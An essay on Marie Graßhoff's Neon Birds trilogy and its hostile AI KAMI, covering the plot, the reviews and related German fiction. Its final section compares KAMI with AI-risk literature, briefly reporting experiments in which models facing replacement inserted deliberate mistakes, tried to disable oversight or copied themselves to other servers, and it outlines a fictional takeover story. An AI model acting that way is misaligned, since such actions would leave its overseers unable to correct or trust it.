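# The hostile AI in Marie Graßhoff's Neon Birds trilogy

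## The three novels and their world in 2101

*Neon Birds*, *Cyber Trips* and *Beta Hearts* are German science fiction novels by Marie Graßhoff that tell one story. It takes place in 2101, some forty years after military scientists built a technology called KAMI and lost control of it. By then KAMI is an artificial intelligence that spreads through a technological virus, which turns people into cyborgs and makes them obey KAMI. A single world government has walled millions of these people into closed regions, where it sends soldiers to fight them and broadcasts the fighting.

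Graßhoff was born in 1990 in Halberstadt, in the Harz region of central Germany. She studied linguistics and the history and business of books in Mainz, then worked for some years as a social media manager at a large agency. She now lives in Leipzig as a freelance novelist and graphic designer.

The publisher Lübbe released all three books as paperbacks within eleven months. *Neon Birds* (464 pages) appeared on 27 November 2019, *Cyber Trips* (446 pages) on 29 May 2020, and *Beta Hearts* (512 pages) in October 2020. The first book came out about a month before the first public reports of a new coronavirus in Wuhan, so its virus, walls and quarantines are not a response to the pandemic. The two sequels were published during the pandemic.

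Lübbe's descriptions of the books are advertising copy, but their change in tone from volume to volume shows which way the story moves. The first describes a war, with cyborgs behind crumbling walls, soldiers celebrated worldwide as stars, sects that worship KAMI as a machine god, and four young adults trying to prevent the end of their civilisation. In the second, millions of people are newly infected and the world is searching for a cure, but the heroine, Andra, wants to make contact with KAMI because she believes the program has developed a personality. In the third, KAMI is a "godlike being", Andra doubts that she should destroy it, and the publisher asks whether humanity deserves saving at all.

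### KAMI, the Moja and the zones

One of the sequels opens with a brief recap of KAMI's origin, which appears in a sample on Onleihe (2020), the service German public libraries use to lend e-books. Around 2060, during a second Cold War, military scientists developed KAMI, a technology made up of swarms of intelligent nanocomputers small enough to work inside a body. It was meant to help soldiers make the best use of their abilities. The trial failed, and the soldiers lost their emotions, moral sense and compassion. Birds then got into the sealed training area and carried the technology around the world. These are presumably the birds of the first book's title.

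In that account "KAMI" is the name of the hardware. In the publisher's descriptions it is a mind with a will of its own, and the virus is its instrument. The two usages are compatible if the swarms form the mind once they have spread through enough bodies. A reviewer of the first book reads it roughly that way, with the virus taking shape in the AI. The second usage matters for the story in 2101, where KAMI is the artificial intelligence that controls infected people. The Moja are infected people who have become cyborgs. The military confines them in exclusion zones (*Sperrzonen*), walled regions that sometimes cover whole countries. Officially the zones exist to wipe KAMI out, but the recap of the first book in Onleihe (2020) reveals that they do the reverse.

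Several of the names are Japanese or sound Japanese. *Kami* means a god or spirit, which suits an AI with worshippers. *Moja* is probably *mōja*, a word for the dead. If so, the humans of 2101 refer to the infected as already dead, which makes it easier to shoot them.

Two terms from AI safety research help describe the accident of the 2060s. *Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. One can happen without the other. For example, people still have control of a misaligned system if it runs on a single machine that they can unplug. In Graßhoff's backstory, misalignment comes first. The swarms were supposed to make better soldiers but made soldiers without compassion. At that point the experiment was still confined to a sealed area and a limited number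 of subjects, and the scientists could perhaps have ended it there before the birds made that impossible.

It is harder to tell whether the early swarms had goals. A soldier who loses all feeling because of an implant may simply have a badly made implant, in which case "misalignment" is too strong a word for the first trial. The word fits the KAMI of 2101 much better. The reviewer describes an intelligence that wants to optimise humanity and would strip people of everything that makes them human in the process. This goal is at least recognisable as a distorted version of the original order, which was to get the most out of a soldier's abilities.

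### One government, no borders

After the Cold War of the 21st century, all governments on Earth fell and a World Council (*Weltrat*) replaced them. The novels give the common enemy and the "cyber trip" as reasons why a single government could hold. The cyber trip, which gives the second book its title, is a means of travel close to teleportation. Borders presumably mean little to people who can cross a continent in a moment.

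Graßhoff shows the effect of the cyber trip in the characters' daily routine. Luke and Flover, two of the four protagonists, study at a military academy in Antarctica and share a flat there overlooking fields of ice. Luke works at a guard station in northern China. In the second chapter of *Neon Birds*, part of the sample at Onleihe (2022), Flover has a little time before his classes after a night patrolling beneath the cities. Luke has left out vegetables for him to cook and gone to start his shift on another continent, which nobody in the scene finds remarkable.

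The World Council's economy would look utopian to many readers. The state has taken over all companies, and everyone receives an unconditional basic income. Most people have given up food from animals, although a black market in it flourishes. Luke and Flover keep a hen called Gerta in their flat, and Flover asks her when she will lay another egg. Climate change and pollution have badly damaged the planet, but people seem to have learned from it, at least in the cities. Ulan Bator, Mongolia's capital, is a green city with planted balconies and façades that glow in neon colours at night. The choice of city is pointed because the real Ulan Bator had some of the worst winter air of any capital in the 2010s, mostly due to coal stoves.

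The reviewer calls this world a wild mix of cyberpunk and solarpunk. Cyberpunk, a branch of science fiction made famous by William Gibson's 1984 novel *Neuromancer*, usually depicts advanced technology in a decaying society, with corporations stronger than any state, bodies full of implants and dirty, neon-lit cities. Solarpunk is a more hopeful branch that took shape around 2010. It imagines societies that live in harmony with nature, with clean energy, plants on every building and a fairer division of wealth. *Neon Birds* takes its implants, neon and soldiers from cyberpunk, and its gardens and basic income from solarpunk.

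The trilogy leaves out cyberpunk's usual villain, the private corporation, because the state owns all companies. The World Council now holds whatever power corporations once had, and it takes the blame when something goes wrong. When the gates of a zone fail in the first book, the protagonists suspect the politicians. One reviewer also finds that the utopia has flaws and an inhuman side on closer inspection.

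### An army with a public side and a secret side

The inhuman side is easiest to see in the military. Between the chapters of *Neon Birds* Graßhoff places invented documents about the Moja, the army, its leading figures and the history of the virus. One of them, in the sample at Onleihe, carries the date 11 October 2074 and the place name Moscow. It is a proposal to one General Alaska Pershing for four new special units, and all four have English names:

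| Unit | Full name | Task | Who may join |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GREAT | General Recruiting and Equipment Administration Team | Administration, recruiting, equipment, public relations | Captains and above |
| AGAIN | Advanced Global Animal Inspection Navigation | Finding and catching infected animals | At the unit's discretion |
| KAGE | KAMI Assimilation Ground Enforcement | Killing all Moja outside the zones, in secret | Captains and above |
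| MaKE | Moja and KAMI Elimination Unit | Fighting Moja inside the zones with the heaviest weapons | Trainees and academy students from the age of 18 |

The general has added a joking note to the otherwise grim document, asking whether someone might reconsider the names. Its writer recommends that a large media contingent accompany MaKE into combat, while the work of KAGE (Japanese for "shadow") falls under the highest level of secrecy. By 2101, the media plan of 2074 has grown into the supersoldiers, technically enhanced fighters with fans all over the world. People who follow the battles in the zones will naturally assume that the Moja are only there. KAGE's secrecy protects that belief, although its agents hunt infected people under the megacities every night.

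Birds caused the original outbreak, and fourteen years later the army still needs a dedicated unit, AGAIN, with its own training camp and animals, to catch infected wildlife. Walls can hold people but are much less effective against anything that flies, so the zones could never have been a complete solution, even by the World Council's own account of their purpose.

The four protagonists are all about the same age in 2101, and the reviewer gives the age of one as twenty-one. They were therefore born around 2080, some twenty years after the first trial and several years after the proposal to General Pershing, and have never known a world without KAMI.

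### Four starting positions

Luke Bible is a cadet at a station that watches over the exclusion zone in northern China. Two years before the story begins, he saw soldiers take away his twin sister, Shiva, and put her in one of the zones. He falsified his CV to get into the military and enrolled in politics at the Antarctic academy, hoping to find out what the zones are and eventually find her. The reviewer finds him almost too gentle for a soldier. He fills the flat with so many plants that watering them takes Flover half an hour. His post has been quiet, and when the Moja attack it in the first chapter, the scientists around him cannot believe it. They mistake the first explosions for earthquakes, the motion detectors have not gone off, and the loudspeakers are announcing a routine evacuation.

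Luke telephones Flover Nakamura, his flatmate and best friend. Flover is the son of Liza Moore, one of the most influential people in the world. He is taking a degree because people expect it of him, but it does not interest him and he would rather draw comics. At night he works for a secret military organisation that finds and kills Moja outside the zones, the task that the document of 2074 assigns to KAGE. Some of those he kills are still human because their infection is not yet complete. He knows far more than Luke about what the army does and believes in it less and less.

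Okijen is a twenty-one-year-old supersoldier and already a colonel. He had his body technologically altered so that he could stand up to the Moja, and after several serious injuries so much of it is machine that he counts as a cyborg himself. His personal mechanic, Byth, used to be his partner. Unlike the people he fights, he still has his emotions and acts under his own control. At the start of the story he has withdrawn from service and lives in Ulan Bator, and Flover receives orders to bring him back to the front.

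Andra is a young hunter from a small village without modern technology, and she faces the Moja with a bow and arrows. After she loses everything in the attack in northern China, Okijen takes her in and patiently teaches her how a city works. These lessons also let Graßhoff explain the world to readers. Andra is the character who later tries to talk to KAMI, and unlike the other main characters, she did not grow up with the army's broadcasts.

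## How KAMI takes people over and how humans resist, book by book

Nobody in Graßhoff's backstory sets out to enslave anyone. The soldiers in the failed trial of about 2060 lost their compassion, but nothing suggests that an outside mind was controlling them. In 2101, such a mind does control the Moja. Control from outside the body is the technology's most dangerous property, and it is unclear when or how it developed in the four decades between.

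It may have happened fairly early. The military proposal of October 2074, in the sample of *Neon Birds* at Onleihe, already uses the word Moja, refers to exclusion zones as already established and names one unit KAMI Assimilation Ground Enforcement. "Assimilation" is an odd word for a disease, and it suggests that the army already believed KAMI was absorbing people. The zones are therefore at least 27 years old when the story begins, so KAMI had a long time to learn from the people inside them.

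### From infection to obedience

The takeover starts when the nanocomputers enter a body, but the infected person remains human for a while. Flover's secret unit kills people at this stage, and he reaches it himself at the end of the first book. According to the recap on Onleihe, he comes home from a combat mission and discovers that his eyes are shimmering blue. He knows what this means and turns to Luke in distress, so the eyes change while a person can still think and ask for help. It is uncertain how long this stage lasts, but Luke thinks it is worth running away with Flover.

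Flover may have caught the virus on that mission, which took him into an exclusion zone. He also had plenty of chances to catch it while hunting Moja under the cities at night.

The virus then rebuilds the body. Lübbe's summary of the first novel calls the Moja "hyperfunctional" cyborgs. In a 2020 issue that includes a review of *Neon Birds*, the German magazine *Phantast* (Madera, Bergschneider et al.) mentions sharper senses, faster reflexes and some abilities that seem almost supernatural. The infected also lose their will and obey KAMI, either during these changes or after them. This loss of will distinguishes them from a cyborg like Okijen.

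Central control puts KAMI at a disadvantage. Madera and colleagues compare the Moja to remote-controlled zombies and conclude that humans can beat them despite the Moja's stronger bodies. The review also criticizes the novel as inconsistent for describing the Moja as superior in intelligence when at first they seem to know only the brutal frontal attack.

That complaint is fair about the fighting, but less fair about how the attack in northern China begins. The station got no proper warning before the gates opened, so somebody probably planned it. If KAMI did, it can plan well enough and is willing to use crude charges because it treats individual Moja as expendable. If humans opened the gates, as the protagonists come to suspect, the reviewer's objection stands.

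### What KAMI wants

KAMI wants to optimise humanity, whatever people lose in the process, so it needs them alive. Every person it infects also becomes part of its forces. Individuals still have little protection. When the gates open in northern China, the Moja kill everyone who stands in their way.

By the same logic, the army executes infected people, because killing them deprives KAMI of future fighters and may stop the virus from spreading further. Madera and colleagues describe a military that is barely containing KAMI, and only through extreme harshness. The policy makes some sense as long as infection is irreversible. But it also means that soldiers shoot people who are still themselves, which wears Flover down until he doubts even his superiors' sanity.

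The sects' worship of KAMI is easier to understand given that the Moja are stronger and faster than other people, and presumably free of grief and fear. Someone who valued these things more than having a self might welcome infection. Such people would be a danger to a defence that depends on guarded gates.

### *Neon Birds*: the zones feed the virus

Flover wants to leave for northern China as soon as Luke calls, but he can't because he has orders to fetch Okijen. After Andra finds shelter with Okijen, the two of them and the mechanic Byth decide to investigate the politicians, whom they blame for the gates' failure. Luke and Flover pursue the same suspicion in other parts of the world.

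The zones turn out to be a breeding ground for the virus, according to the recap at Onleihe. KAMI can learn, and the millions of Moja in the zones give it more than enough test subjects to develop the virus further. Presumably it can test a change in some bodies and copy whatever works to the rest.

Doctors face a milder form of this problem when an antibiotic kills only some of the bacteria, which can leave the most resistant ones to multiply. Bacteria depend on chance mutations, while KAMI can deliberately look for improvements. The World Council's decades of celebrated battles in the zones have probably helped KAMI too, because they test each new version of the Moja against humanity's best fighters.

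The recap does not settle whether the Council knew it was strengthening KAMI, and the events of the first book could support either answer. When Okijen and Andra break into the Council's headquarters to check their theory, the Council takes them prisoner. A government that had made an honest mistake might have wanted to hear them out, but most governments would also arrest people who broke into their headquarters during a war. The Council soon tries everything it has to destroy an unusually strong Moja in one of the zones, so if it had been breeding the virus on purpose, it had clearly lost control of the result. Incompetence and an attempt to hide it would explain both events without any plan to strengthen KAMI.

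Even a well-informed Council would have had no easy solution. Opening the zones would have spread the virus, and killing everyone inside would have been mass murder on a far larger scale than what Flover's unit does at night. The remaining option was a cure, and Lübbe mentions a worldwide search for one only in the second book.

The four protagonists' stories meet in a single zone, though none of them knows it at first. Luke and Flover have to go there on a mission that looks impossible to survive. The Council offers the captured Okijen only one way out, which is to remotely command an operation in that zone against a Moja who seems unbeatable. Luke and Flover escape at the last second. All of Okijen's attempts to defeat the Moja fail, and the Council decides to use a bomb.

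While the military prepares the bomb, Luke and Flover get home. Flover discovers that his own eyes are blue and goes to Luke, who is in shock because he has recognised the Moja on the army's live broadcast as his twin sister, Shiva. The bomb falls on her, but when the dust clears, she is standing unharmed.

Shiva entered the zones only two years earlier, as one of many captives. If KAMI uses the Moja as test subjects, she looks like one of its successes. The Council's strongest response has just failed against her in front of a worldwide audience. The broadcast also ends any hope Luke had of simply finding his sister and bringing her home.

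He has no time to take this in. The military executes infected people, and Flover is now one of them, so the two friends flee. Flover used to spend his nights killing the infected, so he knows how his former colleagues will look for him. Madera and colleagues remark that by this point one no longer knows who the real enemy is. That confusion is easy to understand from Luke's position, because KAMI has taken his sister and is taking Flover, but humans have bombed his sister and would shoot Flover.

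### *Cyber Trips*: a cure or a conversation

The second novel opens in Moscow, the seat of the world government, with a chapter called "Warning". In the Onleihe sample, scientists and politicians run across the marble floor of the entrance hall. Outside, people come out of their houses in the evening light, and some whisper in groups while others walk in circles. Okijen watches through the high windows because his superiors have thrown him out of the command centre. He was frustrated at first, then impatient, and is now uneasily calm. The narration then turns to a Moja woman, presumably Shiva.

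The scene shows a resistance in disarray. The people who are supposed to have a plan are running through the lobby, and the Council now has no use for its most famous soldier, whom it forced to lead the operation.

In Graßhoff's second novel, according to Lübbe's summary, humans suffer a severe setback when KAMI's virus infects millions and robs them of their will. Walls are of limited use against an outbreak this large. The army could hunt down scattered cases in secret, but it can hardly execute millions of people without causing much of the same harm as KAMI. Researchers all over the world start looking for a cure.

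A cure would change the moral position of everyone involved. It could work only if something of the person survives in a Moja, or if doctors can at least stop the process before the person disappears. If so, many of the people Flover's unit killed might have lived had someone found the cure earlier. A cure would matter most to Flover, who still has his own mind at the end of the first book. The prospects look worse for someone like Shiva, who has been a Moja for some time, because removing the machines from her body might not bring back the will she lost.

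Andra instead tries to make contact with KAMI, because she is convinced that the program has developed a personality. This is surprising, since she lost her village to the Moja. But she may be better placed to try than Luke, Flover and Okijen, who all come from the military, which has spent decades treating KAMI as a target.

Her idea of talking to KAMI has some merit. KAMI learns, pursues an aim and directs millions of bodies, so there may be somebody to talk to. If its aim rests on a mistaken idea of what is good for people, a conversation might in principle correct it. Force has worked poorly so far, and a cure would have to keep up with a virus that keeps improving.

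The risks of Andra's plan are just as clear. KAMI has access to millions of people, so it could presumably imitate a personality without having one. Even a real personality might not be kind, and KAMI might fully understand what people lose when it takes them over and still consider the result an improvement. Contact could also teach KAMI more about its opponents than it teaches Andra about KAMI. Her plan depends on KAMI being able to change its mind about what it wants, which a personality alone would not guarantee.

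### *Beta Hearts*: whether to destroy KAMI

By the third novel, civilisation is close to collapse. Lübbe's summary of the book describes a new weapon that once again gives people hope, and a person who seems able to stand up to KAMI. The weapon and the person are probably the same. If so, humanity is returning to the idea that produced KAMI, which began as an attempt to win a war by making people into better weapons. The supersoldiers were a second such attempt, and Okijen's defeat showed their limits.

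Andra now has a mission to destroy KAMI but doubts that she should carry it out. Her doubts come from what she came to believe in the second book. Destroying a virus needs no justification, but if KAMI has a personality, destroying it means killing someone. KAMI's swarms are also inside millions of people, who might not wake up as themselves, or survive at all, if the mind controlling them disappeared.

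The case for destroying KAMI is still strong. It has taken away millions of people's wills, and as long as it exists it can take more. A personality would give it some claim to consideration, but no right to other people's bodies. Andra could accept that KAMI is a person and still conclude that stopping it by force is self-defence. Sparing it would be easier to defend if she could get it to release the people it holds, or at least to stop infecting new ones.

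Lübbe's question of whether humanity deserves saving is fair after the first two books. The human side built the technology for war, walled in its victims, turned the fighting into entertainment and shot people who could still beg for their lives. But a small number of officers and politicians made most of these decisions and hid the worst of them. The public, which cheered the supersoldiers, did not know about Flover's unit or what the zones were doing for KAMI. Millions of the people whose worth is in question are also KAMI's victims, and it would be strange to blame them for the Council's failures. Lübbe's summary does not reveal the ending.

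## How the trilogy was received, and other German fiction about hostile AI

Judith Madera, who edits *Phantast* and reviewed *Neon Birds* for it, found the novel's world exciting and all four heroes appealing, though she thought Flover and Okijen were stronger and more complex than the other two. She liked Okijen at once for his humour, charm and melancholy, and the contrast between his empathy and his brutality in combat fascinated her. Flover interested her as a dutiful agent who has a lot of inside knowledge and is slowly losing faith in the army. She found Luke too colourless at the beginning, and for part of the book Andra seemed to her little more than Okijen's appendage. Madera hoped that *Cyber Trips* would make both characters more distinct.

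Andra probably got a larger part in the later books. She is the only human character named in Lübbe's descriptions of Graßhoff's *Cyber Trips* and *Beta Hearts*. Her thin part in the first book looks like a bigger flaw in hindsight, since she is the one who later has to decide whether to talk to KAMI or destroy it. *Neon Birds* also includes short profiles of its protagonists, but Madera found none of Andra and wondered whether this was a mistake.

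Madera also found the four heroes too similar in age and background, with Andra sliding into a circle of three young soldiers. She would have liked a different perspective. A member of one of the sects might have supplied it, because they are the only people in the book who welcome KAMI. Among the minor characters Madera noticed two very cool women and several clichés. She enjoyed the allusions to older science fiction, such as the mechanical cats, which replace the electric sheep of Philip K. Dick's 1968 novel *Do Androids Dream of Electric Sheep?*

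She reviewed the book favourably, though with a little impatience. Despite plenty of action, it read to her like a long prologue, sustained by the way its protagonists get on with each other. She found the finale very dramatic, and it made her expect an exciting second volume.

Anne Gugler was more positive about the pace. In the Swiss newspaper *Freiburger Nachrichten* of 15 March 2021, she wrote that the novel leaves readers hardly any time to breathe and often gives them goosebumps, and she recommended it to anyone who likes dystopias and science fiction. These comments come from a short extract, with a cut in the middle, on a bookseller's page for Graßhoff's *Neon Birds*. Any reservations she had would likely have been cut from an extract meant to sell the book, so it is weaker evidence than Madera's full review. The two critics were probably also judging different things. Gugler was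 telling newspaper readers whether the story was gripping, while Madera was comparing its prose with that of other cyberpunk novels.

### Are the Moja stupid?

Madera's most serious objection was that the Moja, though supposedly brilliant, at first only attack head-on. The later discovery that the zones serve the virus partly answers this objection. Before the gates open, the Moja in northern China keep quiet behind their enormous walls, and the soldiers at the station have got used to the quiet. If KAMI was using the zones to improve the virus, it had good reason to keep still. Decades of patience would be better evidence of intelligence than a clever battlefield manoeuvre. A wasteful attack could also be worthwhile if KAMI learned from how the defenders reacted.

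But the rest of the objection stands. After so many years of learning, KAMI should have had better tactics from the first page. Graßhoff could have avoided the problem by making KAMI clever and each Moja dull, but the Moja themselves are supposed to be superior. Madera had also read to the end when she complained, so she knew what the zones were for, and that later explanation does not make the early fights seem any smarter.

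### Cyberpunk in a country without much of it

In a survey of German-language fantasy and science fiction in the same issue of *Phantast*, Eva Bergschneider wrote that cyberpunk never really caught on in Germany and named Frank Hebben as one of its few representatives there. She recommended *Neon Birds* to readers curious about solarpunk.

Madera judged the book more by the standards of the older genre. She missed the speed of cyberpunk, its hard and precise language and, to some extent, its virtual and augmented realities. The shortage of virtual and augmented realities is easier to excuse than the rest, because cyberpunk heroes typically enter a digital space to meet an artificial mind, while KAMI's network runs through human bodies and anyone can meet it by climbing over a wall.

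The themes of *Neon Birds* reminded Madera more of Japanese cyberpunk anime than of Western novels. She pointed to the Japanese terms, the mystical side of KAMI and the drawings of the protagonists. She named no titles, but *Ghost in the Shell* (1995) is an obvious candidate. Its heroine, a cyborg police officer, hunts a hacker who turns out to be a program that insists it is a living being and asks for asylum. Andra comes to a similar belief about KAMI in *Cyber Trips*, which Madera could not yet have read.

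Anime is also a plausible influence on a German writer of Graßhoff's age. In another article in the issue, Madera described how Japanese animation had been on German television since the 1970s, though children mostly didn't know it was Japanese, and how a boom in the 1990s brought manga as well. Graßhoff grew up with that boom. Flover, who would rather draw comics than fight, resembles the young German manga artists Madera profiles.

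### Two sequels in a pandemic

*Cyber Trips*, in which millions more people are infected and the world searches for a cure, came out at an unlucky time, in May 2020. Later that year *Phantast* published an issue on hope, *Hoffnung* (Madera, Corzilius and colleagues, 2020). Madera explained in the foreword that the first theme suggested had been plagues. She had recoiled from the idea because everyone was already living with the subject every day, and she did not want books or films about viruses. None of the issue's ten reviews is of a novel by Graßhoff. The theme of hope may be enough to explain that, but the magazine had looked forward to the second volume in spring and had clearly lost interest in the subject by autumn.

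German fantasy and science fiction rarely get much attention from critics. Bergschneider complained that newspaper arts pages still ignored them, so Gugler's review is something of an exception. Thilo Corzilius, a fantasy novelist, argued in *Hoffnung* that the big publishers would take on fewer German-language authors in the genre and buy more books that had already succeeded in English. He expected the interesting work to come from small presses and self-publishers. Lübbe, a big publisher, went against that trend by bringing out three long novels by one German author within a year.

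The printings give a rough idea of how the books sold. The bookseller lists *Neon Birds* in its fifth printing, *Cyber Trips* in its third and *Beta Hearts* in its first. A printing can be any size, so these numbers don't show how many copies were sold. They do suggest that the first book sold more copies than Lübbe had planned for, and that some readers never finished the series, as usually happens with trilogies.

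### KIEM, KAMI and an accidental awakening

KAMI's closest German counterpart from 2019 is probably KIEM, a computer program in the comic *Message* by Cristin Wendt and Ronja Büscher. The comic's first volume came out that year, and Markus Drevermann reviewed it in the same issue of *Phantast* as *Neon Birds*. People build KIEM to solve the problems that climate change has caused. It helps at first, but then concludes that it can protect nature only by ridding the Earth of humanity, and an artificial winter settles over the world.

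Both programs start from an order that sounds reasonable. KIEM's order concerns nature, and it tries to get rid of people because they are in the way. KAMI's order concerns people, so it keeps them and rebuilds them. KIEM's threat is clearer to its victims, and it is hard to imagine a sect that worships it, whereas KAMI has something to offer its followers.

*Message* also begins after humans have defeated its AI, KIEM, which is where the trilogy seems to be heading. KIEM's robots carry on, and soldiers still have to defend the last cities. One of them, Avarus, has lost his brother in an attack and then receives a message from him. Like Luke, he is looking for a sibling the machines have taken. The comic suggests a problem for Andra's mission in *Beta Hearts*, because destroying the AI that controls an army does not necessarily stop the army. Drevermann found the elements familiar, above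 all from the *Terminator* films, in which the military computer Skynet turns on humanity, but he thought Wendt and Büscher had combined them well.

Andreas Brandhorst's thriller *Das Erwachen* ("The Awakening", 2017) takes place much closer to the present. A former hacker accidentally releases a computer virus that links powerful computers worldwide, and a machine intelligence emerges from the network. If KAMI's mind formed when its swarms had spread through enough bodies, Graßhoff uses the same idea with people in place of computers. Her version is harder to undo because switching off KAMI's network might mean killing the people in it, whereas switching off Brandhorst's computers is possible in principle but would do terrible economic damage.

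### What German critics look for in fictional AI

By 2024 the subject was big enough to be the main theme of *Das Science Fiction Jahr 2024*, a yearbook on the genre (Wylutzki and Kettlitz 2024). In the opening essay, the novelists Judith and Christian Vogt sort fictional AIs into killers that revolt against their makers and machines with feelings that often serve people or care for them. They attribute the killer stories to a guilty conscience, since humans know that they are damaging each other and the planet and fear that a rational machine would condemn them for it.

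KIEM fits this description almost perfectly, but KAMI does not. KAMI finds people inadequate and wants to improve them, more like an overambitious doctor than a judge. The Vogts also note that nearly all fictional AIs have a body, unlike the AI programs of 2024, and that many are soldiers who have to fight in place of fragile humans until they rebel. In Graßhoff's trilogy, humans instead fight for the AI, which has taken over millions of their bodies.

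The subtitle of Hans Esselborn's essay in the same yearbook lists consciousness, reprogramming and world domination as three sore points of AI novels. The trilogy touches on all three, though the characters who are reprogrammed are mainly human.

Another essay in the yearbook, by the novelist and critic Dietmar Dath, shows how much of a problem that is for one theory of machine minds. Dath discusses *Welcome to Boy.net*, a 2024 novel by the American writer Lyda Morehouse in which a conference on the Moon has replaced the test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. Under Turing's test, a machine counts as thinking if a person who converses with it cannot tell that it is a machine. But people see minds everywhere, even in dolls, so Morehouse's conference recognises a program as truly intelligent only if it can resist revision. By this standard, a program's personality was never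 real if someone can get a different one by changing a few lines of code.

If a real personality must be able to resist revision, KAMI probably has one, since it has resisted everything the army has tried. But the same rule implies that Luke's sister Shiva never had one, because KAMI turns her into an obedient fighter by changing something in her body. No reader who has met Luke will accept that. The ability to resist revision may show how well a mind is protected, but it is a poor test of whether a mind exists.

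### Left off the reading list

In *KI in einigen Genres der Gegenwartsliteratur*, Ulf Abraham (2026), an expert on the teaching of German at the University of Bamberg, looks at AI in fiction from the previous eight years with a view to using the books in schools. He does not mention Graßhoff. One reason may be that he considers cyborgs unproductive for the theme of AI. This is reasonable for someone like Okijen, who has machine parts and his own mind, but much less so for the Moja, whose bodies are the only form in which most people ever meet KAMI.

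Abraham returns to cyborgs when he discusses *Vega*, Marion Perko's two climate novels of 2022 and 2023. In the novels, set in 2052, a corporation wants to use AI to extract and market a seventeen-year-old girl's magical power over the weather. Abraham concludes that the result would really be a cyborg, and imagines the girl with chips in her brain. The danger in *Vega* comes from the company that owns the AI. Such companies no longer exist in Graßhoff's trilogy, where the state runs the economy.

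Abraham distinguishes four stories that novels tell about AI. It can be a tool, it can become an independent android, it can take over the running of society, or it can live with people in a partnership where each makes up for what the other lacks. KAMI starts out as a tool and, without becoming an android, goes on to rule the Moja, which is an extreme case of the third story. Andra tries to make contact in the hope that the fourth is possible.

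Theresa Hannig's *Pantopia* (2022) tells that fourth story with a happier outcome. An AI called Einbug secretly builds a network and studies people, much as KAMI might, but then joins forces with its two developers to establish a new social order across the world. Hannig lets readers follow Einbug's thoughts as it tries to understand humans. In *Neon Birds*, the heroes see KAMI only from the outside, so they and the readers have to guess at its intentions.

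Karl Olsberg's young adult novel *Infernia* (2023) comes closest to Andra's dilemma. Sixteen-year-old Emma becomes convinced that Jero, a soldier in a computer game, has real feelings. Her schoolmate Mario argues that people must assume a program is suffering if it behaves as though it were. The game company threatens Emma with legal action and only takes her seriously after players have been hurt in real life. By then the AI behind the game is out of control, and nobody can switch it off. In the end, Emma, Mario and the developers negotiate with Jero, who acts as the AI's ambassador.

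Abraham finds this ending naive. Olsberg suggests that letting young people help develop the game will avert the danger, and avoids the question of whether international politics could regulate AI. Abraham also dislikes the subplot about secret military use of the game, which he thinks discredits AI research. He might well say the same about KAMI's origin in an army laboratory. Graßhoff has more to say about regulation than Olsberg does. No rival states undercut her World Council and no companies lobby it, yet it still runs the zones in which KAMI grows stronger.

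## How KAMI compares with arguments about AI risk, 2019 to 2026

Graßhoff does not seem to have said publicly that the trilogy is an argument about real AI. Comparing KAMI with research on AI risk is therefore a reader's interpretation, and even a close match may be a coincidence. Most of the relevant works appeared after the trilogy's last volume. One exception, *Human Compatible* by UC Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, came out in October 2019, a few weeks before *Neon Birds*.

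### An order to improve people

Russell objects to the usual way of building AI, in which engineers give a machine a fixed objective and the machine looks for the best way to achieve it. People are bad at listing everything they care about, and a capable machine will sacrifice whatever they leave out if that helps it achieve the objective. Russell compares them to King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and then could not eat. In another of his examples, a machine told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives people tumours so that it can test its drugs on all of them at once.

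KAMI fits this argument well. The scientists wanted soldiers who made the best use of their abilities, and presumably nobody thought to add that the soldiers should keep caring about other people. Compassion can slow a soldier down in a fight, so a machine that wasn't told to preserve compassion might treat it as a fault. The cancer example also resembles the exclusion zones, where KAMI has millions of test subjects for what it regards as an improvement.

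*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) describes two ways an AI can end up with the wrong goal. Developers train modern systems by rewarding certain behaviour, and a system has to infer from those rewards what they want. Sometimes the reward is wrong. In a boat-racing game, an AI that earned points for hitting targets along the course learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, and never finished the race. In other cases the reward is right but the AI learns a slightly different goal. One system learned to collect apples, along with shields for protection against monsters, and kept collecting shields in a world without monsters.

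KAMI's trial looks more like the boat race. If the scientists judged the swarms by how well the soldiers fought, they rewarded the wrong thing, and the damage showed during the trial itself. The shields are a better comparison for what happened later, when birds carried a technology meant for soldiers to people who had never asked to be improved.

Even a well-chosen goal can be dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that very different final goals lead a machine to the same intermediate ones, which he called instrumental convergence. More resources help with almost any goal, and so does staying switched on. Russell's example is a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. Salib and Goldstein point to experiments in which versions of Claude and GPT-4 learned that systems with different goals were about to replace them. Some of the models slipped deliberate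 mistakes into their answers, tried to disable their oversight or copied what they took to be themselves to another server. The researchers had set up these situations to see whether models would do such things, so the results are weak evidence of how often models do them elsewhere.

Neither argument depends on the AI hating people. Russell's machine gives people tumours because it needs patients for drug trials, and a robot might disable its off switch just so that it can fetch coffee. KAMI's actions don't require hatred either. It spreads, gains bodies and resists destruction, but it would do all of this with almost any goal, so readers can't infer much about its goal from its conquests.

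The match is weaker for KAMI's goal itself. Most badly specified goals have nothing to do with improving people, and an AI pursuing one would have no reason to keep anybody alive. The closest parallel to KAMI in Russell's book is the software that chooses what social media users see. The software's objective is to get clicks, and Russell argues that it can do this by changing users to make them easier to predict. KAMI also finds it easier to change people than to give them what they want.

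Russell's remedy is a machine that is unsure what people want, learns it from their behaviour and accepts being switched off, because a person who tries to switch it off probably has information it lacks. KAMI's method would defeat this remedy, because once KAMI controls someone's body, that person's behaviour is no longer evidence of what they want. If KAMI watched the Moja to find out whether they were content, it would see only behaviour that it controlled.

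### One will in millions of bodies

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tell a story of AI takeover in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their AI, Sable, escapes from the company that made it, copies itself to other computers, obtains money and recruits human helpers. It then releases an engineered virus that causes cancer. The survivors need AI to develop treatments, so they entrust more and more to it, until machines can run the economy and Sable no longer needs people. Yudkowsky and Soares present this as one of many possible routes to takeover. They compare the situation to playing chess against a much stronger player, who will clearly win even though nobody can predict the moves.

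Both stories have a virus, but Sable's makes people dependent on AI for a while, whereas KAMI's turns them into its forces. Using infected people as forces is the least realistic part of Graßhoff's takeover. An AI that could design nanocomputers to steer a human body could presumably design robots, which don't need food or sleep. It could also pay people or persuade them to help. The sects that worship KAMI are therefore closer than the Moja to the worry in arguments about AI risk, because they would help it willingly.

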